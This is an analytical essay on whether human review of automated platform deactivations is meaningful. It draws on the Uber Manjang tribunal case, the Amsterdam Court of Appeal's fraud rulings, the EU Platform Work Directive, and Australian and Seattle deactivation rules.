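Uber gave the tribunal a different explanation. Its couriers could choose whether software or people compared their selfies with their profile photos. In a human check, three specialists looked at the selfie, and the courier failed if at least two saw no match. If the software rejected a selfie, three people reviewed that result too. According to Uber, Manjang had completed 43 checks since September 2020, had passed all 36 for which he chose software, and had failed only one, a human check on 1 December 2020.

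Uber said the April deactivation followed four login attempts whose locations and times suggested that more than one person was using the account. By the time of *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2023), the company had disclosed the rule it said it had applied, known internally as "McFly", under which four such events plus one earlier failed photo check led to deactivation. Uber argued that this was not fully automated because people had carried out the photo check or, at least, the courier could always have chosen a human check.

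Uber conceded that it had mishandled the complaint. First-level support passed it to second-level support, but neither sent it to the Incident Response Team, which was supposed to carry out reviews. People wrote the messages that followed the first notice, but the support team had no access to the facial verification records. Uber could not establish what review, if any, lay behind Ken's assurance. It attributed the failure to human error and denied that race played a part.

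Manjang's account reopened on 16 September 2021, 139 days after he lost it. By then he had started the conciliation process that comes before a tribunal claim. A campaigner quoted in a statement from his union, the ADCU, said Uber reinstated him after he had filed the case, but the judgments date his claim form about two weeks after the reinstatement. Uber accepted that it had not messaged him to say he could work again, but said he went online about half an hour after the account reopened.

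The company explained the reversal by saying that, for privacy reasons, its reviewers could no longer view the selfie from the failed December photo check, so they could not confirm the failure. Staff later recovered the picture and decided it was dark but probably showed Manjang.

Even in Uber's own account, it is hard to find anyone who reviewed Manjang's deactivation in the spring of 2021 and had the authority to reverse it. The specialists who judged one photograph in December could not have assessed login attempts that happened almost five months later, so their vote contributed to the April decision but did not review it. The vote was also probably wrong, and under the rule it still helped to close his account. The support agents corresponded with Manjang but could not see the verification records, and the team that was supposed to review deactivations never received his complaint.

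None of this is a judicial finding. In 2022 and again in 2023, Employment Judge Frazer refused Uber's requests to dismiss the claims without a trial. In the Employment Tribunals' 2023 judgment, she described the deactivation as automated but left open how much people and software had each contributed to it and to the review that followed. The case was about race discrimination, so even a trial might not have produced a ruling on Article 22 or its British equivalent.

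The case ended in a financial settlement, so the final hearing that the tribunal had scheduled for November 2024 did not take place. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, had funded the case together with the ADCU and announced the settlement in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Uber settled without admitting liability, according to the EHRC's slides *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. The company continued to deny that automated facial verification had caused Manjang to lose his access, as The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks* reports.

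After the settlement, a spokesperson told BBC News (*Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*) that Uber's identity check included "robust human review", so that the company did not make decisions about people's livelihoods "in a vacuum, without oversight". This may be a fair description of the photo check, since a vote among three specialists is more than many systems offer. But Manjang had asked for someone to reconsider the loss of his account, and Uber had conceded that his complaint never reached the team responsible for that.

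*Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports Uber's assurance after the fine that people are now involved in deactivations. The same doubt applies here, because the assurance would be true whether specialists with full authority assess every case or agents like Ken answer the complaints.

### Responsibility without control

A reviewer without authority can do harm as well as fail to help, because other people may treat the decision as hers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on Air France Flight 447. She argued that people tend to blame the human operators of complex automated systems even when those operators had limited control over what happened. Her title compares the operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs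 the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operators absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner used self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger data and content moderation at Facebook as examples of people carrying responsibility for decisions that a machine has largely made. He proposed criteria for judging whether a person has real agency or the company has added them for appearances. These include the person's time, qualifications and information, and whether they have the authority to change the decision.

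Ken, a support agent in the Manjang case, fits this pattern. The judge referred to "Ken's decision" of 1 May and expected the tribunal to examine how Ken had concluded that the deactivation should stand. At a trial, the lawyers might therefore have spent hours on Ken's reasoning, even though Uber said Ken's team could not see the verification records.

Uber may well be right that its staff made a human error, but the procedure relied on agents without those records to recognise which complaints belonged with the Incident Response Team. Some agents were bound to get that wrong, so the people who designed the procedure share the responsibility. A company that blames its agents will probably retrain them, when it might instead change the procedure by giving them access to the records or sending every request for human review straight to the team that can decide it.

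The comparison with Elish's cases is limited because investigators and newspapers named the pilots and plant operators, while support agents mostly remain anonymous. The platform usually benefits in a less dramatic way, by being able to tell the worker, and perhaps a regulator, that a person was responsible for the decision.

### Whether escalation can supply the missing authority

A reviewer without authority to restore access cannot provide oversight on her own, but she may still contribute to it, because platforms rarely assign all the work to one person.

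An agent who cannot restore access may be able to pass the case to somebody who can. If that person assesses it properly, the driver has received a real review, and it makes little difference to him that the first employee had no authority. Large companies need some arrangement of this kind, because a specialist cannot answer every question about a forgotten password. But the existence of an escalation route is not enough, since Uber Eats had one in 2021. To count as meaningful involvement, escalation needs at least the following:

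- The worker's request starts it, and the agent cannot refuse to pass the case on.
- The whole file goes with it, including everything the worker has sent.
- It reaches a particular person who is on duty and has the authority to restore access.
- That person has to decide by a deadline that is short compared with the income at stake.
- The worker receives the outcome and the reasons for it.

Manjang's complaint met none of these conditions. He asked for a human and got more messages from support, the review team never received his file, and he waited 139 days for a reversal that Uber did not tell him about. Ferhat's second agent started a proper escalation when she sent the notice to a specialist, but she could not make the specialist act on Monday instead of Tuesday.

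An agent may also have more influence than her formal powers suggest. If managers adopt her recommendation in 98 cases out of 100, whether she recommends keeping a block or lifting it, she could be the one who really decides. This follows the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, where the CJEU looked past the bank's formal power to decide because the score usually settled the outcome. A regulator who looked only at the organisation chart would miss the agent's influence. But the platform would need records to support the claim, particularly records of what happens when she recommends restoring access. If managers nearly always accept "keep the block" and often reject "reopen the account", she mainly influences decisions to keep accounts blocked.

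Some platforms may prefer to divide authority between two people, as finance departments often do when one employee approves an invoice and another releases the money. A platform could have an analyst assess the driver's evidence and a shift manager reopen the account. This can work if the manager either acts on the analyst's assessment or reads the file herself.

Dividing authority between an analyst and a manager works badly if either can block a restoration but neither can restore access alone. Suppose the analyst recognises 80% of wrongful blocks, and the manager, who sees only a one-line summary, approves 75% of the analyst's recommendations to restore. Only 60% of wrongly blocked drivers get their accounts back (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). The figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, since restoring access takes two approvals and keeping the block takes none. The platform could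 correct this by also requiring two people to approve any block that lasts longer than, say, a day.

The best reason to limit an individual agent's power to restore accounts is the risk of corruption. Access to a platform is worth money, so an agent who can reopen any account alone could sell reinstatements or grant them as favours to relatives. Drivers might also threaten an agent who they know can reinstate them. Identical cases may also end differently if each agent decides alone.

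Platforms can deal with much of this without taking authority away from every reviewer. They can assign files at random, log every restoration and have a second person check a sample afterwards. Requiring two signatures before an account reopens makes sense when a passenger has reported an assault, because a wrong restoration could put somebody in danger. It makes less sense for Ferhat's detours, where a wrong restoration would at worst mean a few more padded fares before an audit caught it. Platforms can limit what individual agents may do and still have meaningful human involvement, as long as someone who can reopen an account is on duty whenever the software is blocking people, including on a Friday night.

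## When a reviewer has power but the review is only symbolic

On paper, the fraud reviewers at Uber's Krakow office had the authority that the support agents in the Manjang case lacked. According to Uber, it permanently closed an account for fraud only if two reviewers agreed, so either could have blocked the closure. But the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that three drivers had lost their accounts through solely automated decisions, because Uber had not shown that the reviewers made a real difference.

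### Four rulings that press reports merge

Two separate cases against Uber led to four rulings on drivers accused of fraud.

| Date | Court | Drivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | District Court, in Uber's absence | Six | Solely automated; Uber must restore the accounts |
| 11 March 2021 | District Court | Four, in a separate case | Human involvement was meaningful |
| 4 April 2023 | Court of Appeal, in the four drivers' case | The same four | Solely automated for three of them |
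| 5 October 2023 | District Court | Two of the four | Uber owes €584,000 for not obeying the appeal ruling |

Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing* reports that Uber lost the February case by default. The court annulled the deactivations and gave Uber one week from service of the judgment to reverse them. In Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, an Uber spokesperson called the judgment "automatic and not considered", which is similar to the drivers' complaint about their deactivations. The spokesperson also said Uber had not known about the case. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had served the summons at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

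The February judgment contains almost nothing about human review, whoever is right about the summons. When a defendant does not appear, a Dutch court generally grants the claim unless it seems unlawful or unfounded. Nobody had described Uber's reviewers to the judge or questioned them.

The confusion comes partly from the dates. Lecture slides by the Leiden law professor Zwenne (2022) date the default judgment, ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1415, to 24 February, but the court published it only on 14 April, according to Butler's *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (2021). Uber won the other case between those dates, so a newspaper reader might have thought the court had changed its mind within a month. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) dates the judgment itself to April. It also describes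 the claimants as three drivers from the UK and one from Lisbon, who appear to be the four from the other case.

### The review that Uber described

Van Helden (2021) explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* that Uber had accused the four drivers of two kinds of fraud. One was collecting cancellation fees by posing as both passenger and driver, and the other was manipulating the app to identify the more expensive rides before accepting them.

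Uber told the District Court that its software only detected possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. Two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber deactivated the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the appeal, adds that the software was called ERAF and applied dozens of rules. The protocols required staff to analyse facts beyond the software's data before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

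This review could come after a temporary block, but according to Uber it came before the permanent deactivation that the drivers challenged. Uber could therefore accept that a human must be involved before the decision and still argue that it had complied.

The procedure rightly tells staff to look beyond the flag, and requiring two employees to agree protects the driver. How much it protects him depends on how the reviewers work, even when every team follows the rule. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 30% of false flags. If the two judge independently, both make the mistake in only 9% of cases (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09). If the second reviewer copies the first, the figure stays at 30%, and if both simply follow the software, it is 100%.

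The District Court accepted Uber's description and held that there had been "meaningful human intervention". WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, dates the ruling to 11 March. The court also ordered Uber to give two of the drivers access to the data behind its decisions, Computer Weekly reports. But the finding on human involvement seemed secure. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) called the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had taken the decisions.

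### What the Court of Appeal found missing

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments on Uber and Ola, and reversed most of the March ruling. Metikoš (2023) places the refusal of one driver's request in ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, which matches the deactivation case, in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a scholarly commentary on all three judgments. The other two, 796 and 804, arose from data requests by other Uber drivers and by Ola drivers.

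By then Uber had described its procedure at length. The court wanted to know what the procedure had done for these drivers, and found several gaps:

- **The reviewers' contribution.** Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, according to BDK Advokati, although its protocols told them to examine more than the software's data.
- **The reviewers' qualifications.** The trade publication TaxiPoint reports that Uber had not made clear the qualifications and level of the staff in Krakow.
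- **Contact with the drivers.** The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four or let them give their side.
- **Examples from other cases.** WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes the lack of any example or number of cases in which staff spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided, on the basis of that conversation, whether to close the account.

Uber's privacy notice at the time did not help the company's case, because it gave deactivating users for fraud as an example of automated decision-making.

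The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute that. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible. This is fairly thin evidence, because a reviewer who has already made up her mind can still hold an interview. But a conversation at least gives her a chance to hear information the software did not have.

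BDK Advokati concludes that drivers must have a real chance to give their view before the platform decides. That is sensible advice, but it may go further than the judgment, in which the lack of contact was one gap among several. A platform with detailed records of what its reviewers checked might have persuaded the court without interviewing the drivers.

WageIndicator's summary of the appeal gives the opposite result. It correctly reports the court's criticism of the Krakow team, but then states under "Ruling" that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention. That must be wrong, because Metikoš and BDK Advokati both report that the drivers largely won. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised Ekker, reports the same and notes that the appeal overturned the earlier finding on human review. WageIndicator most likely copied the District Court's 2021 result, which the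 paragraph closely resembles.

The court's best-known phrase comes from its finding, in WageIndicator's summary, that Uber had failed to show that the manual investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, shortens this to a finding that the reviews were only a symbolic act. The fuller version is a conclusion about Uber's evidence, so it leaves open the possibility that the staff in Krakow worked carefully and Uber presented their work badly. Another platform with the same procedure and better records might win.

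The legal result was the same for Uber. After the 2026 fine, the company reportedly claimed that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which is hard to accept because the Court of Appeal had found three such cases.

### Who had to prove what

The March 2021 ruling and the appeal reached opposite conclusions about the same procedure, largely because the courts treated the lack of information differently.

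In Dutch civil cases, a party normally has to prove what it asserts, but a statement that the other side does not contest counts as proven. As Gellert and colleagues explain, Uber won in 2021 because it had described its risk team and the drivers had not contested the description. The court did not have to ask whether the team had examined anything.

That rule works well when both sides know the facts, but a driver in London who has received a message about fraud does not know who opened his file in Krakow, how long they spent on it, or whether anyone opened it. Pitane Blue reported that, after the ruling, the unions objected that it put too much of the burden of proof on workers. They had a point, although the drivers could have told the court that nobody had contacted them, and this lack of contact counted heavily on appeal.

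By contrast, Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require the company that controls the data to be able to demonstrate that it complies. In slides that cite the appeal judgment, Zwenne (2024) presents these articles alongside the Dutch rule and asks whether they reverse the burden of proof.

The drivers could win without a complete reversal. They had to argue that software had profiled them and that they had lost their accounts as a result. BDK Advokati reports that Uber did not sufficiently dispute the profiling, and the loss of access was obvious. Uber, which had the files and employed the reviewers, then had to explain what the reviewers had contributed. A general description had been enough in 2021, when nobody challenged it, but it was not enough in 2023.

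This is a fair way to divide the work, because Uber could look up what happened in each case and the drivers could not. But if platforms must be ready to prove every review, some will have their staff paste a standard justification into each file, and the reviewers will have less time for the evidence.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but Metikoš explains that the appeal court limited this right to *solely* automated ones. A driver therefore has to show that the human review was symbolic before he can get the explanation that might help him show it. He can still request his own data, which may reveal which trips the software flagged, but probably not how it weighed them. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision's logic even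 though the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch approach, a platform owes drivers less explanation of its software once it employs a real reviewer, an odd incentive that the Austrian approach would remove.

### Why describing the reviewers cost Uber €584,000

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had affected the decisions and roughly how much weight each had, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. Uber had refused, arguing that its fraud rules were trade secrets and that disclosing them would help people evade the checks. That worry is reasonable, since a driver who learns that the software flags the tenth cancelled trip can stop at nine. But the court held that withholding everything was disproportionate because Uber could protect its secrets by giving partial information.

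On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, is the most detailed account. The €584,000 equals 146 daily payments of €4,000. Unlike a regulator's fine, the penalty is owed to the drivers, and the judge refused to cap it.

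Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review but, according to the ADCU, nothing meaningful about the profiling that came before it. This was consistent from Uber's point of view, because if trained employees made the final decisions, explaining a decision meant explaining what those employees did. In its public reply, Uber said that specially trained safety teams had reviewed the flagged accounts and that the court had confirmed people carried out the review.

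Both statements may be true, but the Court of Appeal had already found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. It had classed the decisions as solely automated, so Uber had to disclose the software's reasons. The District Court treated Uber's answer as an attempt to reargue the earlier case. The judge added, as a suspicion rather than a finding, that Uber "may" be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

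The difference matters to a driver who wants to defend himself. Suppose the platform tells Ferhat that two trained specialists examined his account under internal protocols and agreed that he committed fraud. He can only reply that they are wrong. If it tells him instead that nine of his trips were more than 20% longer than the route on the platform's map, he can answer that the map shows a closed bridge as open.

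### What makes a review symbolic

Whether a review is *symbolic* depends on what the reviewer would have done if the worker had been innocent. Suppose the software correctly flags a driver for booking fake trips on a second phone, and a specialist spends an hour confirming it. He would have lost the account without her review, but the review still had a purpose if she would probably have caught a mistake and kept the account open.

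Clifford and colleagues, writing about the 2021 rulings, warn that a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 leaves considerable room to avoid the rule. A platform could escape it by adding a person who approves everything. They discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Paul de Hert and Guillermo Lazcoz to rewrite the article so that it covers any decision made "without meaningful human intervention". Clifford and colleagues think the present text already does this if courts read it sensibly, and the Court of Appeal's judgment supports their view.

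A reviewer with full authority may still follow the software because she lacks time, independent evidence or the willingness to disagree. These causes look the same from outside because she confirms the flag in each case, but they need different remedies.

Suppose Ferhat's reviewer has the city's notice and three minutes to decide. She works in Krakow and the notice is in Dutch, so she would have to translate it and compare its dates with nine trips. She confirms the block because the list of trips looks bad. The platform could solve this by hiring more reviewers or flagging fewer drivers.

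Extra time would not help a reviewer who has nothing new to look at. If she had an hour but only the software's list of trips and the same outdated map, she would recalculate all nine distances, find them correct, and confirm the block with more confidence than before. A second reviewer would do the same, so a rule requiring two votes would not protect Ferhat here. The reviewer needs information from outside the system, and the easiest way to get it is usually to ask the driver. A driver who has committed fraud may lie, but she can check a claim that a road was closed. A platform may also worry about warning a fraudster that he is under investigation, but he already knows once his account is blocked, so this is a weak reason not to contact him.

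The reviewer may also confirm the block even when she has the time and the evidence. Pressure from a supervisor can cause this, but so can experience. If the last 200 flags seemed right, she may read the notice from the city as an excuse. Experiments on automation bias examine how strong this tendency is. More training on fraud may make it worse if all the examples are guilty drivers. She needs to see cases where the software was wrong and to learn what happened to drivers after she confirmed a block.

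The gaps in Uber's evidence only loosely match these causes. Evidence of contact with drivers would have shown that the reviewers had a source of information besides the software. Details of their qualifications would have indicated whether they could recognise an innocent explanation. Uber could have shown how long each review took with a simple log of when the reviewer opened and closed the file.

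### Whether a reviewer who always agrees can be meaningfully involved

A reviewer who never disagrees with the software may still be reviewing each case properly, at least for a while. Suppose that 2% of the software's flags are wrong and that she catches every mistake she sees. The chance that her first 50 files contain no mistakes is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so she could easily agree with the software 50 times in a row. The chance of no mistakes in 500 files is about 0.004%. If she still hasn't disagreed by then, she is almost certainly missing errors, or the software is much more accurate than assumed.

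But nobody knows the 2%. A platform might cite its reviewers' constant agreement with the software as proof that the software is accurate, then cite that accuracy to explain the agreement. To avoid this circular reasoning, someone would have to reinvestigate a sample of the cases without seeing the flag or the first reviewer's conclusion.

A reviewer's files can help show whether she is assessing each case. If she is, she will sometimes mention a fact that was not in the automated flag, ask the driver a question, or leave a case open while she waits for a document. Her reasons will also differ from one driver to the next. If she writes "pattern consistent with detours" in every note, she may still have thought about each case, but the platform will struggle to prove it. Overriding some suspensions is not enough proof either, because she could lift every tenth one at random without assessing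 any of the drivers.

Uber could have shown the court a few such files with the names and the most sensitive fraud rules removed. Even a file in which staff listened to a driver and then closed the account might have helped, because according to WageIndicator's summary, the missing examples were of conversations that led to a decision *whether or not* to deactivate. In the fourth driver's similar case, the software raised a suspicion, Uber's staff interviewed the driver and the driver still lost the account, but the court accepted that a person had really been involved.

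## Where software may suspend first, and what review must follow

In the Krakow cases, the Amsterdam judges had to infer from Uber's evidence whether its reviewers had really taken part, because Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify what a person must do or when. Several newer laws on platform work are more precise. One approach forbids software from suspending anyone, so a person must decide first. The other lets software act at once and regulates what the platform owes the worker afterwards.

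### Only a person may suspend

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, takes the stricter approach. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other equally harmful decision. The rule covers self-employed drivers as well as employees. It applies to both temporary and permanent deactivations, so there is no need to argue about whether a short suspension is serious enough to qualify.

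Under this rule, the software could flag Ferhat's nine trips on Friday at 18:40, but a person would have to decide whether to block him. If nobody was on duty, his account would stay open until somebody was. The text concerns decisions about the account of "a person performing platform work", so somebody has to decide about Ferhat specifically. A platform might reply that a manager had already decided by approving a rule that nine long trips lead to a block, but that is hard to reconcile with this wording.

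The weak point of Article 10(5) of the Directive is that it does not say how carefully the human must decide. Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and protects these staff from reprisals for doing so. But Article 10(2) describes staff who oversee and evaluate the *impact* of decisions, and it is unclear whether it also covers an employee who approves blocks one by one.

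A platform would be taking a risk if it filled that night shift with someone who approves every flag in ten seconds. The GDPR still applies, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has already shown that a court may give such a review little weight. Data protection authorities can also fine a platform for breaching the Directive's rules on automated management, up to the maximum for the most serious GDPR breaches.

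The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, so it can suspend the account first and explain later that day. It must also provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. That person must have enough authority to explain the decision, but no more is required, so they may be unable to reverse it.

If the worker asks for a review, the Directive requires the platform to give a precise, substantiated written reply without undue delay and within two weeks. A platform that has infringed the worker's rights must correct the decision within two weeks of *adopting* it. If correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation.

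These two periods can give conflicting deadlines. If Ferhat first complains ten days after the block, the platform has until day 24 to answer him, but it should have corrected an unlawful block by day 14. A careful platform would meet the earlier deadline, and national lawmakers could usefully say that platforms should.

The Directive's biggest improvement on Article 22 may be that its rights to an explanation and a review cover decisions that software has *supported* as well as those it has taken. A driver blocked by a careless specialist can therefore still ask for a review, which Article 22(3) would not give him. The Directive also removes the odd incentive in the Dutch case law on explanations.

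However, the duties to explain, review and correct do not apply to "business users", a category from a 2019 EU regulation on businesses that reach consumers through online platforms. Some self-employed drivers might fall into this category. If a platform established that its drivers did, it would not owe them those duties, but it would still need a human to make the decision.

The directive takes effect through national law, which member states have until 2 December 2026 to adopt. Until a state does so, a suspended driver there still depends mainly on the GDPR.

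### When the GDPR lets software decide alone

If no person takes part in a suspension, the platform needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), usually contract or consent.

The contract exception depends on necessity, so it is a poor fit for Ferhat's detours, where the platform could leave his account open while a specialist checked the map. The platform may object that its staff can't check so many flags, but it chose the threshold that produces them.

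A stolen account fits the contract exception better than an assault report does, because blocking the account protects the driver, who is a party to the contract. An assault report concerns the safety of a passenger, who is not a party to the driver's contract. A government that wanted platforms to suspend drivers automatically after such reports would do better to use the exception for decisions authorised by law and write the safeguards into a statute.

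Consent is an even weaker justification, because a driver who cannot work until he taps "agree" has hardly made a free choice. If the platform offered a real choice, it would need human reviewers for the drivers who refused, and would then have trouble explaining why those reviewers couldn't check everybody.

Where an exception does apply, the driver can use the safeguards in Article 22(3). In *Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 credit-scoring judgment that Mike discusses, the CJEU held that the right to information about an automated decision exists mainly so that people can use these safeguards, and that a company cannot refuse all explanation by citing trade secrets.

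Article 22 sets no deadline for the human to intervene. The GDPR's general rule on requests, in Article 12(3), requires the company to act without undue delay and to report what it has done within a month, extendable by two months if requests are complex or numerous. Those limits are tolerable for somebody who wants a copy of their data but far too long for somebody who has lost their income.

The Digital Omnibus would make the contract exception easier to use. It would remove the best argument a driver like Ferhat now has against automatic blocking, which is that a human could have made the decision. PPC Land says the analysis of Uber's conduct "would have looked different" if the proposed text had been law. That is plausible for the automated blocks, but the AP also fined Uber for failing to inform its drivers, which the change to Article 22 would not have excused.

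The proposal is not yet law. It would amend the GDPR but leave in place the Platform Work Directive's requirement that a human make the decision. It may therefore matter more for loan applicants than for drivers, once the member states have put the Directive into national law.

### The case for blocking first

Requiring a person to approve every suspension before it takes effect could put passengers at risk. Suppose a passenger reports at 23:00 that her driver assaulted her. If nobody reads the report until 09:00, he could pick up a dozen more passengers that night. Most people would want the platform to suspend him immediately, even if they thought the report might be mistaken.

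But this is an argument for speed, and a trained employee on night duty can read a report and suspend an account within minutes. The platform needs software to act alone only for those minutes, unless it has chosen not to have staff on duty at night.

The case for automation is stronger when an account may have been stolen. Software can compare a face with a profile photo in seconds, and the real account holder usually wants the block. If the software is wrong, a second check can correct the mistake quickly. But face recognition can fail repeatedly for the same people, who then lose work each time even though they pose no risk.

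With fraud, the harm is mostly money, so it is possible to compare the two mistakes directly. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *h* the hourly loss if a guilty driver keeps working, and *w* the hourly income that an innocent driver loses if blocked. Blocking before the review prevents more harm than it causes when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *w*.

Suppose software flags drivers for padding fares with detours, and 80% of its flags are correct. A guilty driver overcharges by €4 an hour, and an innocent driver would earn €25 an hour. For each flagged driver, blocking prevents an average of €3.20 an hour in overcharges (0.80 × 4) but costs an average of €5 an hour in innocent drivers' earnings (0.20 × 25). On these invented figures, the platform should wait for human review before blocking. If a gang were charging trips to stolen cards at €300 an hour, the platform should block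 the accounts at once.

The length of the review does not appear in the formula, because a longer review increases both losses in the same proportion. A platform therefore can't justify blocking first by saying that its reviewers are slow, although slow reviews do increase the loss from a wrong choice.

The platform could also take a milder measure than a block, such as holding back the disputed part of Ferhat's fares until a specialist has looked at them. The Platform Work Directive still requires written reasons for holding back pay, but he would be waiting for perhaps €20 and could keep working.

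The articles of the Directive contain no exception for emergencies. A large platform can comply by having someone on duty at all hours. A delivery company with twelve employees would find this harder, although it could share a night team with other companies or hire a contractor. With someone always on duty, an assault report would get a human decision within minutes, and an innocent driver would have at least one person look at his case before being suspended. The EU's choice seems defensible for assaults and detours but more doubtful for stolen accounts, where even a ten-minute delay can put a passenger at risk and a human adds little to the first decision.

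### Australia's rule for urgent suspensions

Australia lets platforms act first and gives the worker a hearing afterwards. Its *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* took effect on 25 February 2025. It protects "employee-like" workers, a legal category that includes many self-employed drivers and couriers. A platform normally has to warn these workers before starting the deactivation process, to give them a chance to improve.

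The platform can skip the warning if it has reasonable grounds to think the matter calls for immediate suspension. The Code's examples are health or safety, the loss of a licence, fraud or dishonesty, and conduct that the platform is referring to the police or a regulator. One complaint may be enough. Ferhat's platform could probably suspend him under the fraud example, if nine long trips on an outdated map count as reasonable grounds.

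The platform may suspend a worker before notifying him. It must then tell him, as soon as reasonably practicable, why it is considering termination, when the suspension began and how he can respond. He may respond in writing or ask to talk to a representative of the platform, and he can bring a support person, such as a union delegate, but not a lawyer acting professionally. A human representative must consider his response before the platform decides whether to end his access.

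That is the only step for which the Code expressly requires a human, and it depends on the worker responding. Suppose a customer makes a complaint that would justify deactivating a courier if true, and the courier misses the notice while in hospital. The platform may treat the complaint as established because he did not answer. He could then lose his account permanently without any guarantee that a person had assessed the complaint.

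The procedure also does not apply to deactivation for serious misconduct. This makes some sense, since a platform should not have to send a series of notices to a violent driver. But a driver whom a passenger falsely accuses of violence may then get less of a hearing than one with poor ratings.

Workers qualify for protection only after working through the platform regularly for at least six months, and many never do. Averaging 60 hours of paid work a month, or paid work on three days a week, is enough to qualify as regular, but time spent waiting for orders doesn't count. HR Legal (2025), an Australian law firm, describes a worker named Panwar who had logged many hours online but lost his claim before the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, because of a nine-week gap in his activity.

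The Australian Government changed the rules in June 2026 through the *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Amendment Instrument 2026*, so some details of the original text may no longer apply to a worker suspended today.

### What the Fair Work Commission has decided

Two early cases about low customer ratings at Uber Eats ended differently. Fair Work Mate (2025), a website that summarises the Commission's decisions, reports that in August 2025 the Commission was not satisfied that Uber had followed the Code when it deactivated Rahul Kumar, a courier. Another courier, Hasnain Ali, fell below the company's minimum satisfaction rating of 85%. According to HR Legal, he lost because Uber had sent the required warnings and both notices of deactivation.

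Passenger complaints also produced different results. Fair Work Mate (2026) reports that in 2026 the Commission upheld an Uber driver's deactivation after one rider said the driver had asked for payment outside the app and another said he had cancelled the ride and demanded a bank transfer.

The DiDi case of the same year had the opposite outcome. A passenger accused a driver of racist behaviour during a trip on 8 January 2026. The driver reported the incident to DiDi, a ride-hailing company, which suspended him, extended the suspension and permanently deactivated him on 27 January. According to Fair Work Mate's (2026) summary of the decision, the Commission found that DiDi had acted unfairly and had not complied with the Code, and ordered it to reactivate him. The Commission accepted the case even though he had applied before receiving the final notice.

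Whether the platform had followed the procedure was central to both the Ali and DiDi cases. This gives platforms a good reason to send the right notices, but it doesn't necessarily make them assess the evidence well, and a platform that follows every step could still believe the wrong person.

The Australian system's more valuable feature is that the Commission can order a platform to restore an account. Under the GDPR's right to human intervention, a driver goes back to the company that blocked him, and if its reviewer refuses, he has to persuade a regulator or a court to act. An Australian driver can go to a tribunal that routinely handles reinstatement, but he still has to wait. The DiDi driver was suspended for almost three weeks before the company even made its final decision.

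### Seattle's two weeks of notice

Seattle protects income by delaying most deactivations. Its ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. It applies to companies with at least 250 app-based workers worldwide and counts blocking a worker's access to the platform as deactivation, as the legal news site Mondaq explains.

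In Seattle, a company must normally give an app-based worker 14 days' notice before deactivation, including the specific incidents and all the records it relied on. It can deactivate a worker immediately only for "egregious misconduct" or where another law requires it, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' notice to workers, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance*. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle City Council passes bill to protect app-based workers from 'unreasonable deactivation'* reported in 2023, when the council passed the ordinance, that it also requires human review of all deactivations.

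This makes Seattle closer to the EU's Directive than to Australia, even though both Seattle and Australia make exceptions for urgent cases. Under Seattle's general rule, a worker can read the evidence and challenge it while he is still earning. Ferhat would benefit from this rule unless a suspected detour counts as egregious misconduct, in which case he could lose his access on Friday night, just as he did in Rotterdam.

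Seattle's rules also restrict the reasons for deactivation. According to Fair Work Center, a local workers' organisation, prohibited grounds include customer ratings alone and unsubstantiated complaints. Ali's low rating would therefore not have been enough by itself in Seattle, however many warnings Uber had sent.

The company must investigate fairly, show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and keep the penalty proportionate. But Seattle can enforce this ban on "unwarranted" deactivations only from 1 June 2027, according to a guide by its Office of Labor Standards. Until then, the office can deal with a missing notice more easily than with a well-documented but unjustified deactivation.

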